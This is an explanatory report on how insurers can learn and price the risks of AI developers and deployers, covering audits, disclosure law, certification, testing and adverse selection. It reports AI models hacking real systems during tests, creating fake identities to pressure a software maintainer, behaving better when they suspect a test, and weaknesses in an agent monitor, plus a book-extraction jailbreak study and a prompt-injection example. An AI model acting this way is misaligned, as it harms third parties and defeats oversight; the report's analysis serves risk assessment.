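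Developers also have numbers that help them forecast the next model, such as pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI published its record going back to GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, in November 2026, so some of the figures were about four years old before outsiders saw them. Anthropic followed on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan (2026) remarks that labs rarely share this kind of data.

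### Why the knowledge stays inside

Few people can do this work, and insurers employ hardly any of them. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that auditing an AI system's components and code requires technical experts whom most insurers are unlikely to have in-house. When METR studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks on essentially one question. That is far more labour than an underwriter could spend on an applicant who will pay a premium of $250,000. Developers also recruit from the same small pool of experts that insurers would need. METR disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined it.

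Thorough testing also takes a lot of computing. Even specialist evaluators depend on the developers for it. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers meter use. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies devote something like 10,000 times as much computing to their own models as outsiders can use. That is a rough figure from a social media post, but even a much smaller ratio would mean that a company sees its models do things that no outsider has seen.

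Trade secrets are a harder obstacle, because the figures most useful for predicting a model's future would often help a rival build a better model. A developer might share them with an insurer under a confidentiality agreement, but it would have reason to hesitate if the insurer also covered its competitors.

Fear of litigation discourages companies from sharing records, and sometimes from making them. A frank log of near misses helps engineers, but it would also help a plaintiff prove that the company knew of a danger. CSIS reports that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI rose nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, and a coalition of state attorneys general opened an investigation into OpenAI in June 2026. California now requires large developers to report on their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff welcome this because insurers failed for two decades to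 collect comparable data on their own about cyber attacks.

Even the knowledge that reaches insurers soon becomes outdated. Trout and colleagues estimate that building an AI agent, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with roughly ten years for cars and fifty for nuclear plants. This short cycle could help insurers learn faster than they did with earlier technologies, but only if they receive each lesson while it still applies.

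### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest recent example of a developer opening its records to an outsider. It examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research, so no underwriter could take a loss frequency from it. But it shows how much an expert outsider can learn with the company's cooperation, and how much of that the outsider can then pass on.

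METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic and called the access unprecedented. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the evaluators worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

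The evaluators' main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When the evaluators included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. They could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

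Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence behind them, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to take the most important part on trust. METR pointed out that companies might give it less access in future if it criticised their redactions.

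Brinsa recounts an episode from August that shows why an underwriter might want more than a developer's public risk report. In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. These figures were close to Anthropic's early-warning line, and METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed it, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. An underwriter who had tied a condition of cover to that line would have wanted to read the private version.

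Outsiders also missed some information that was public. Mowshowitz observes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Yet about six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the public system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Insurers without staff who follow such documents will miss even what developers publish.

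METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were significantly uncertain about it. An insurer who obtained every redacted page would have closed the information gap but would still have faced the same uncertainty as Anthropic.

### What the surveys measure

Most underwriters deal with product makers and deployers, and they know little about what these clients are doing either. CSIS writes that insurers cannot see which models their clients run, what the clients use them for, or whether the controls they describe exist. Two surveys from 2025 are the usual evidence for the size of this gap.

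In the middle of that year, the Lloyd's Market Association ran its opinion survey on possible losses in professional indemnity, cyber, product recall, and accident and health insurance. Underwriters made up 94% of respondents. Nearly half of respondents thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise* surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September. Only 21% said their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents, while 74% planned to deploy such agents within two years.

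Trout and colleagues compare the two figures and see a significant disconnect. They are probably right about its direction, but the percentages are not comparable enough to subtract one from the other. The executives were judging their own companies against a higher standard ("mature") than the one the underwriters applied to other people's companies ("adequate"). The underwriters were also considering all uses of AI, including simple ones, whereas the 21% refers to autonomous agents. A company with no agents can manage its AI well without a mature model for governing them. In addition, Deloitte sought out organisations at the leading edge of AI adoption, and there is no reason to think that they resemble the clients of the Lloyd's market. Trout and colleagues add that the underwriters' clients may really be better than average because underwriters turned away the worst applicants, but they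 doubt that this explains the whole difference.

In the Lloyd's survey, nearly half of the underwriters called their clients' AI controls adequate without any records to consult. If they set premiums on that belief, they will charge too little wherever the controls are inadequate.

### What the developers did not know

In the summer of 2026, several developers found that their models had broken into other people's computers. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that it was testing how well Claude models could hack. The instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package into a public software repository. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried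 to hide what they did, but it concluded that they had dismissed evidence that the systems were real, and it judged their behaviour misaligned.

Meta confirmed a similar incident in which one of its models entered another company's systems, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed intrusions at three companies, according to The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). METR has published an investigation of how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

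A developer learns of an incident no later than the day it discloses it, and the incident may have happened well before then. An insurer that relied on Anthropic's announcements would have known of none of the four incidents if it signed a policy on July 29, and would still not have known of all four if it signed in mid-August.

Better questions might not have helped. If an underwriter had asked, before anyone noticed the misconfiguration, whether the company's hacking tests were cut off from the internet, an honest engineer would probably have said yes. The company would have concealed nothing, because it had the same false belief as the insurer.

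A fifth case, in July, also involved Claude Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the model and had deliberately given it internet access without safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and, as Bot Mutiny also reports, created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. Because the institute ran the test, its staff were better placed than Anthropic's to notice the problem first. Both organisations published detailed accounts about three months later, in October.

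The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the incident had happened, and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real and unconnected person did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers separately asked the model about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. An underwriter who relied on the model's stated views, or on a test that only asks questions, would have been badly misled. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were probably being tested. This could be because they are safer or because they behave better when they suspect a test. Neither the developer nor an insurer can yet tell how much each explanation contributes, and the answer would change the expected loss.

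A developer's incident log also contains only what its monitoring catches. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. They found several weaknesses in the July 21 version and published their findings in October. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. A clean log from before the fixes would have been weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

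### What insurers know better

A developer can count its model's wrong answers but seldom finds out how much each one cost. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google, alleging that false statements by an AI search feature lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Google's records might contain the false statements, but they would not show which contracts were cancelled or how a court will rule.

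Insurers routinely price this kind of consequence. They know what lawyers charge, how many complaints turn into lawsuits, how long the suits last and how much it takes to settle them. Trout and colleagues expect that wrongful death claims against AI companies could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They base this on the defendants' wealth and the youth of the people who died, as any liability insurer would. Testudo Global, a specialist AI insurer, compiled the lawsuit figures that CSIS uses.

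Insurers also see claims from many companies. A hospital whose AI agent deletes records knows about one accident, but an insurer with claims from forty companies can see that the same fault disrupts a retailer for an afternoon and gets a hospital sued, or that most of the losses trace back to one supplier. The developer sees all these customers too, but mainly through usage data, and only some of them will report the consequences of a fault.

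An expected loss needs both kinds of knowledge. Suppose a developer's tests show that a customer service agent gives a seriously wrong answer once in 100,000 conversations, and that a client will have 20 million conversations in a year. The developer can predict 200 serious errors. The insurer knows from other businesses that about one such error in 50 leads to a claim, and that the average claim costs $40,000. Together they get

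20,000,000 ÷ 100,000 ÷ 50 × $40,000 = $160,000.

The developer could not have supplied the last two figures, and the insurer could not have supplied the first.

Few AI claims have reached insurers, so for now they have to take those last two figures from older kinds of claim. This works fairly well for a chatbot that misquotes a price, since businesses have always paid for their employees' mistakes. It works less well for frontier developers, which have faced the largest AI lawsuits themselves. Anthropic is paying its copyright settlement out of its own funds, so its lawyers probably know more than any insurer about what such a case costs.

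## Getting and checking the information

In May 1760 a London underwriter named Charles Boehm sold a £10,000 policy that would pay if a foreign enemy captured Fort Marlborough, a British trading post in Sumatra. The fort's governor, Roger Carter, bought it through his brother in London to protect his own trading goods. The fort was six to eight months away by sea, so Boehm could not inspect it.

Carter knew much more, as Pearson recounts in *Carter v Boehm*. In August 1759 he received a letter reporting that the French had planned to attack the fort the year before but dropped the plan. In September he and a colleague warned the East India Company's directors, in confidence, that the fort could not hold out against the French. Six days later he wrote to his brother about insurance. The French took the fort in April 1760, a few weeks before Boehm signed the policy, though the news could not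 yet have reached London.

Boehm refused to pay because Carter had not told him these things. When the dispute reached the Court of King's Bench in 1766, Lord Mansfield explained that the facts needed to calculate a risk "lie most commonly in the knowledge of the insured only". The underwriter has to trust the buyer to disclose them all. If the buyer leaves any out, even by honest mistake, the policy is void.

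Carter still won, because everyone in London knew that Britain and France were at war and Boehm had not asked about the condition of the fort. Mansfield held that an insurer cannot complain that the buyer failed to mention what the insurer already knew, ought to have known or chose not to ask about. By the same reasoning, an insurer could hardly cancel a chatbot policy because the buyer never mentioned that chatbots sometimes produce false information. The insurer would have a much stronger case if the buyer's engineers had found a particular flaw and kept quiet about it.

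### What the duty to disclose achieves

Mansfield's rule lets insurers cover things they cannot inspect. Boehm could price the insurance from the buyer's description of the fort, because he would owe nothing if the description was dishonest. Without the rule, he would have had to send somebody to Sumatra or charge every buyer as if an attack were imminent.

The Insurance Act 2015 now governs what British businesses must tell insurers when buying cover. A buyer must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to show a prudent insurer that it should ask more. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision about whether to take the risk or on what terms. The Act treats a company as knowing what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know, but the company must also make a reasonable search of the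 information available to it. If engineers at the refund company found that 3 in every 100 attacks got an unauthorised payment out of the agent, the company would probably have to disclose this even if no manager had read the test report. Managers who suspect a problem and deliberately avoid looking into it count as knowing about it.

Before the Act, an insurer's only remedy was to cancel the policy from the start. The notes to the Insurance Act 2015 explain that it can still do this if the buyer concealed something deliberately or recklessly, but that other cases call for a proportionate remedy. If the insurer would have charged more, it can reduce its payments in the same ratio. Suppose the refund company paid $250,000, and the insurer can show that it would have charged $350,000 had it seen the test report. On a $1 million claim it would pay

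$1,000,000 × 250,000 ÷ 350,000 ≈ $714,000.

American courts trace their law to the same case but generally ask less of buyers outside marine insurance, who mostly just have to answer the insurer's questions truthfully.

The duty does not help with facts the buyer cannot get, such as its model supplier's private test results. It also tends to help insurers only after a claim, because they seldom discover concealed facts until they investigate one.

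### Questionnaires and the Travelers case

In March 2022, International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for cyber cover. The company said it protected administrators' accounts with multi-factor authentication, which most cyber insurers had begun to require. Its chief executive and a person responsible for network security signed the application. The policy, worth $1 million according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), began on April 4.

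Ransomware hit the company in May. Travelers investigated and alleged that the company had used multifactor authentication (MFA) only for its firewall, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). Travelers sued to cancel the policy in July. By late August the two sides had agreed to treat it as void from the beginning, leaving no past or future cover for anyone (Insurance Journal, 2022). They settled before a judge ruled on whether the company's answer about MFA was false.

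Travelers had some reason to check. The company had told it that hackers used an administrator's username and password in an earlier ransomware attack, in December 2020, and that it had since improved its security. Travelers might have discovered the problem before the policy began if it had asked for the login settings. Instead it found out through a claim. If the hackers had chosen another target, Travelers could have kept covering for years a company that it says it would have rejected.

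Applicants can give insurers false answers without meaning to. Joerg Proeve, a former chief operating officer of a cyber insurance agency, recalls in the Insurance Thought Leadership article that about half the applicants who ticked the box for multi-factor authentication had not set it up properly. Honest mistakes are even easier to make about AI. A company may say that a person reviews its agent's decisions when that person approves hundreds an hour without reading them. Asking for a number helps the underwriter check, such as the share of the agent's proposed refunds that staff rejected last quarter. If staff rejected none, either the agent is performing very well or staff aren't checking its proposals, and the underwriter can ask for a sample of approvals to find out which.

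Some questions are about the system's design, which an applicant is less likely to misjudge. Trout and colleagues mention a "rule of two" for agents, which says an agent should have at most two of three risky powers: handling input from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating with the outside world or making important internal changes. The refund agent has all three, because it reads messages from strangers, looks up order histories and pays out money. An attacker could hide an instruction in a complaint and have the agent act on it. An underwriter can spot this risk from one page of honest answers, but can't tell from them how often such an attack would succeed.

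### Certification and the state of AIUC-1

An underwriter need not check every answer from a company that holds a certificate, because an auditor has already compared the company with a published standard. The certificate's value depends on what the standard measures. Trout and colleagues distinguish AI standards that require particular measures from those that require particular results, much as a car standard could require brakes or a maximum stopping distance. ISO 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to plan its own testing but sets no required scores, and it does not mention hallucinations, the false statements that AI models make with apparent confidence. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends ways to measure and reduce hallucinations but offers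 no certificate.

AIUC-1, which the insurance startup AIUC launched in 2025, is the standard most directly aimed at agents. It prescribes specific safeguards against hallucinations, such as filters that check whether a source supports an answer, and an agent must reach set scores in tests to be certified. Trout and colleagues, who make this comparison, disclose that three of them work for AIUC. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser gives a more independent account in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He reports that the standard has more than 50 controls and that AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

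The process typically takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes computer security. AIUC's staff first help the applicant find and fix gaps. According to Sensiba, one of the auditing firms, an accredited auditor examines the running code, settings and logs, and the agent then receives thousands of hostile prompts.

AIUC-1 gained recognition quickly in 2026. In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) began letting certified companies display the mark in its public registry. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced a joint certification for the business risks of AI. Sensiba received full accreditation on November 4, and two weeks later the financial software company BlackLine announced that it had earned the certificate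 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026). The standard is still too new for anyone to know whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

Zeltser's main worry is how many roles AIUC plays. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business. They have a point, but the insurer Beazley backs AIUC's policies, so AIUC may feel those losses mainly through harm to its reputation and the risk of losing Beazley's backing.

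Underwriters also need to check what a certificate covers. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the applicant chooses what to submit for certification. A company could certify the agent that answers questions about opening hours and leave out the one that issues refunds. Even if the certificate covers the agent being insured, most of the underwriting remains to be done, because an agent that trades shares and one that summarises documents might pass the same tests but expose an insurer to very different losses.

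The public sees only successful assessments, so it cannot tell a company that failed from one that never applied. An underwriter should ask whether the applicant has ever failed an assessment and which gaps the assessor found. Zeltser advises buyers to request the latest quarterly results as well, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### Benchmarks that compare models

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that anyone can use to compare models. Underwriters can read many of the results for free, and those results can reveal large differences between products that look alike.

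Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess when they do not know a fact. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All four are leading models, so buying a leading model does not guarantee that a company avoids the problem.

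The figures are easy to misread, because they leave out the questions that a model got right. Imagine one model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, and another that answers 40% correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest. Their shares of wrong answers are

0.10 × 0.59 = 5.9% and 0.60 × 0.11 = 6.6%.

The second model guesses far less readily but still gives slightly more wrong answers. An underwriter would need to know both numbers and what the client uses the model for. A customer service agent that looks up every answer in the company's documents may do much better than its underlying model from memory, or worse if the documents are out of date.

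A wrong answer on a benchmark also doesn't cost anyone money. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, underwriters would need a measurement that predicts how often losses occur, a way to get from frequency to cost, and a way to add up the result over many policies. Proeve had not seen anyone demonstrate this in public. He also cites a June 2026 report by Gallagher Re, which concluded that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose". That is right for setting premiums, but benchmarks are still useful for deciding which applicants to question harder. A client whose model guesses 59% of the time should be able to explain what stops a guess from reaching a customer.

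### Tests of the client's own system

Two products built on the same model can fail in very different ways, because their makers give them different instructions, data and safeguards. The next check, which costs more, is therefore to test the product itself on the work it will do. For the refund agent, testers might write several thousand realistic complaints, some with missing receipts or contradictory dates, and count how often the agent pays the wrong amount. In a system of several agents that pass work to one another, testers can also use what engineers call chaos testing, feeding false data to one agent to see whether the others catch it or spread it.

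These tests reveal common failures well and rare ones badly. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a serious error, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. A clean run of 1,000 conversations therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. For a client with 20 million conversations a year, that would still allow

20,000,000 × 0.003 = 60,000 serious errors.

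To show that an AI system gives seriously wrong answers in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, testers would need to run about 300,000 conversations without finding one. Computers can run that many, but somebody has to decide which answers count as seriously wrong, and another AI system usually does most of the marking.

A bad result appears as a failure rate, which makes it easy to use and fairly easy to manipulate. An applicant can choose gentle test cases, or repeat the test until it gets a good score. The underwriter should ask who wrote the cases, how many times the company ran them and whether the tested version is the one customers use. (How such a rate enters the premium is a separate matter.)

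### Red teaming

In red teaming, testers attack a system on purpose to learn how badly it can fail, whereas ordinary tests measure how often it fails in normal use. The testers might try to make the refund agent reveal another shopper's address or send money to an account of their choosing. Trout and colleagues recommend testing with long conversations, because a model that refuses a request at first may comply by the tenth message.

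Red teaming can also reveal differences between similar products. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four commercial models would reproduce copyrighted books. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and measured how much of the book it reproduced nearly word for word. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied without any trick and reproduced 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter novel. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent many slightly garbled versions of the request until one worked. Claude then reproduced some books almost completely. GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many attempts, soon refused to continue, and reproduced only about 4%.

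How the models rank depends on how hard the attacker tries. Claude was among the safest of the four against a casual user but the worst against a determined one. An underwriter who asked only whether the model refuses to reproduce books would have got the wrong answer for at least one kind of claim. The researchers also used different settings for different models, so the percentages are rough. A copied chapter becomes a loss only if the publisher finds out, sues and wins.

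An attack that works only occasionally can still be a serious finding. If 3 in 100 attempts succeed and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

An attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly defeat an agent that a company describes as "97% resistant" to attack, unless something blocks the attacker after the first few attempts. A good test report therefore gives the number of attempts as well as the damage done. It can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet, so a report that finds no problems is most informative when the testers were skilled and had plenty of time.

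### Audits with inside access

An auditor inside the company can read unpublished logs, code and tests, and can ask engineers what worries them. Only this method could uncover a near miss or a safeguard that the company has quietly switched off. It also costs the most. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show how much work one question can take, and how much of the answer the company may withhold from everyone else.

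Proeve explains that some insurers prefer not to know about weaknesses in a client's network, because an insurer that finds one and does nothing could face a negligence claim. The dilemma is worse with AI, because there may be no patch for the weakness. An outside auditor who reports to both the insurer and the developer could help, as long as the contract states who must act on a finding and by when.

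Frontier developers in the United States are about to hire such auditors. The White House said on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and engage outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The deadline for setting minimum standards for the companies' internal controls is January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for engaging auditors.

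How much an insurer learns from an audit depends on whether it may read the report. An underwriter would learn far more from a full report, including the findings that the company has not yet fixed, than from a system card, but very little from a statement that the audit took place. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers offer meaningfully lower premiums to applicants that allow deeper access, which would at least give companies a reason to share.

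### When a good result misleads

Some models behave differently when a situation looks like a test, which is one possible reason newer Claude models attacked less in the UK AI Security Institute's replays. Underwriters can reduce this problem by asking for evidence from real use, such as a random sample of last month's conversations, and comparing it with the test results. If the agent makes far more mistakes with customers than with testers, the tests were either too easy or looked too much like tests.

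Test results also go out of date. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network that the same institute had hardened, with no planted route in and no human help. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A client that had passed a security test against weaker models would have been a worse risk than its certificate described, even if the certificate was accurate when issued. NIST (2026) published a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, to support continuous monitoring and updating of AI security.

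Quarterly tests are a reasonable compromise. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 1.7-fold in three months and eightfold in a year. But changes the client makes matter more than the time since the last test. A refund agent that keeps the same model and powers may change little in a year, but if the client switches its model the day after a test, the result is no longer valid. Insurers should require a new test whenever the client changes the agent's model or powers, as well as on fixed dates.

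Finally, the company that wants the certificate usually picks and pays the tester. Testers who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient, and Zeltser notes that auditors who promised fast and easy reports have already damaged trust in SOC 2, a widely used security audit. Even testers who take no fee may have ties to the companies they examine. Trout, Dattani and Kvist report in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that one of AIUC's founders sits on METR's board and another used to work at Anthropic. An underwriter should know about such ties, though they are not evidence of bias, and should ask to speak to the tester without the client present.

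### Submission checklist for a deployer

A deployer can put its answers on one page and attach the documents. Trout and colleagues recommend that underwriters ask about many of these items.

| What to provide | What should worry the underwriter |
|---|---|
| Every agent in use, with its model, version and purpose | A list without versions, or one that staff cannot complete |
| What each agent can do without approval, with money limits | An agent with all three powers in the rule of two |
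| The person responsible for AI risk, and that person's authority to stop an agent | Someone who cannot describe the main safeguards |
| Last quarter's approvals, rejections and reversed actions | Almost no rejections, and nobody who checks a sample |
| Incidents and near misses, with the number of tasks completed | An empty log at a company that does little monitoring |
| Tests of the live system, with dates, number of trials and who paid | The developer's benchmark scores offered instead |
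| The full red-team report, including successful attacks and repairs | A one-line pass |
| Certificates, their exact scope, the latest retest and any failed assessment | A certificate for a different agent |
| Supplier contracts, including liability caps | A cap far below the likely loss |
| Planned changes of model or powers during the policy | A refusal to report changes or repeat the tests |

### Submission checklist for a frontier developer

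A frontier developer will want a confidentiality agreement first, and may insist that named people read some of the documents on its premises.

| What to provide | What should worry the underwriter |
|---|---|
| Models on sale, models in internal use and launches expected during the policy | Cover requested for "all models", with no account of the next one |
| Risk reports without redactions | Private estimates close to a danger line that the public version plays down |
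| All safety evaluations, including unpublished ones, with failures and number of trials | Only the results from the system card |
| How often models remark that they are in a test, and how they behave when they don't | No attempt to measure this |
| Incidents and near misses, with the dates they happened and the dates staff noticed | Long delays between the two |
| What the monitoring covers, and the results of outside attempts to evade it | Training runs or internal agents that nobody watches |
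| Success rates for attacks on safeguards, and the time taken to fix each weakness | Old attacks that still work |
| Sources of training data, licences and known disputes | Data whose origin nobody can trace |
| Usage by sector, and the liability terms in customer contracts | Heavy use in medicine or finance that the company has not studied |
| Lawsuits, regulators' inquiries and settlements | Cases that the underwriter first reads about in the press |
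| The outside auditor's name, fee, scope and unresolved findings | No permission to speak to the auditor alone |

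## How hidden risk and hidden conduct change premiums

A company that completes such a checklist will still know more about its own risk than the underwriter does. It can also become less careful once it is insured. Economists call these problems adverse selection and moral hazard. Their models make fairly exact predictions about premiums, and researchers have tested some of those predictions using car insurers' records.

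### Why safer buyers leave

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which owners know whether their cars are good but buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them, and the average car on sale gets worse. In Akerlof's example, cars are worth between 0 and 2 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. At a price *p*, only people whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth *p*/2 to its owner and three-quarters of *p* to a buyer. Because the average car is worth less to buyers than the price, whatever the price is, nobody buys one, even though each car could have been sold at a price that benefited both sides.

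In insurance, the buyer knows the quality of the risk. Akerlof wanted to explain why Americans over 65 had trouble getting medical insurance when insurers could have charged them more. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. His explanation was that a higher price drives away the healthier applicants, so the insurer has to raise the price again.

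The same thing can happen to AI companies. Suppose three companies sell refund agents that look alike from outside. Staff approve every refund at one company, only large refunds at another and none at the third. Their expected annual losses are $1 million, $3 million and $8 million. Each would pay up to 1.25 times its own expected loss for full cover, which comes to $1.25 million, $3.75 million and $10 million. The three kinds of company are equally common, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. Ignoring its costs, it charges the average:

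($1m + $3m + $8m) ÷ 3 = $4m.

At $4 million, the safest of the three companies refuses to buy, and so does the middle one, which would have paid almost that much. Only the riskiest company buys, and its claims average $8 million, so the insurer has to double the price. The riskiest company still accepts. The new price matches the average claims of the only remaining customer, though the other two companies may complain that insurers overcharge for AI.

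Suppose the insurer now has a test that identifies only the riskiest kind of company. It charges that company $8 million and offers the others their average of $2 million. The safest company still finds this too expensive. After it leaves, the price for the middle company rises to $3 million, which that company accepts. If a test identified all three, they would all buy cover, at $1 million, $3 million and $8 million. But the safest company values cover at only $0.25 million more than its expected loss, so it will stay out if the test costs it more than that. A thorough audit could therefore fail to help the safest companies.

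The insurer does not have to require the test. If it costs $100,000, the safest company will volunteer. The insurer would then have to charge the other two an average of $5.5 million, so the middle company will volunteer too. The riskiest company saves the fee, but its refusal reveals that it is the riskiest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) described this kind of behaviour when it awarded the economics prize to Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz. Spence had shown that people with favourable private information may take costly, visible steps to prove it. A missing AI certificate is weaker evidence of high risk for now, because the standards are so new that most careful companies don't have one either.

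The result also depends on how much companies value insurance. The safest company would keep buying it at the shared price of $4 million only if it valued the cover at four times its expected loss or more. It might if, for example, a large retailer refused to sign a contract without proof of insurance. Such requirements can keep safer companies in the market, though the safest would be paying $3 million a year towards other companies' losses.

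Akerlof also found that trade survives when both sides have the same estimate. If the three companies knew no more than the insurer, each would expect to lose $4 million and would pay up to $5 million, so all three would buy at $4 million. Shared uncertainty does not by itself drive safe buyers away, so an insurer can do reasonably well until its customers test their own systems and keep the results private.

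Trout and colleagues think the risk of adverse selection is high by default for AI agents. They give the example of two financial-advice voice agents that look similar, although only one has robust output filters and proper human oversight. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* estimates the effect of charging a single price across a simulated portfolio of 25,000 agent tasks. Customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. Basing prices on the customer's profile and a log of the agent's actions cut the average error from $17,700 to $569.

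That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the losses used to judge the prices were generated by the researchers' own rules. An insurer could also have learned some of the important facts by asking, such as whether the agent can move money or only read data. On 5,000 real coding tasks, the risk score taken from the logs was higher for a failed task than for a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

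### Policies that make buyers sort themselves

An insurer can also learn about its customers from the policies they choose. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, studied a market in which safe and risky customers know their own chance of an accident but insurers do not. Insurers offer full cover at a high price and a small amount of cover at a much lower rate. Risky customers choose full cover because they are likely to need it, while safe customers choose the small policy.

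For example, suppose two AI companies each have $20 million and could lose $10 million of it in one incident. The chance of that is 2% a year at the safe company and 10% at the risky one. If both dislike risk moderately (in technical terms, if they value money by its logarithm), an insurer could offer these two policies:

- $10 million of cover for $1 million a year
- about $2.3 million of cover for about $45,000 a year.

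The risky company would save $955,000 by choosing the small policy, but it would have a 10% chance of an uninsured loss of $7.7 million. With these numbers, the saving just offsets the risk. If the insurer offered any more cover at the low rate, the risky company would take it and the insurer would lose money. The safe company therefore has to go without three-quarters of the cover it wants. If the insurer could see the safe company's risk, it would sell that company the full $10 million of cover for $200,000.

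The risky company gains nothing from this, since it pays the full price of its own risk either way. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that if risky customers disclosed their risk, safe customers would be better off and nobody would be worse off.

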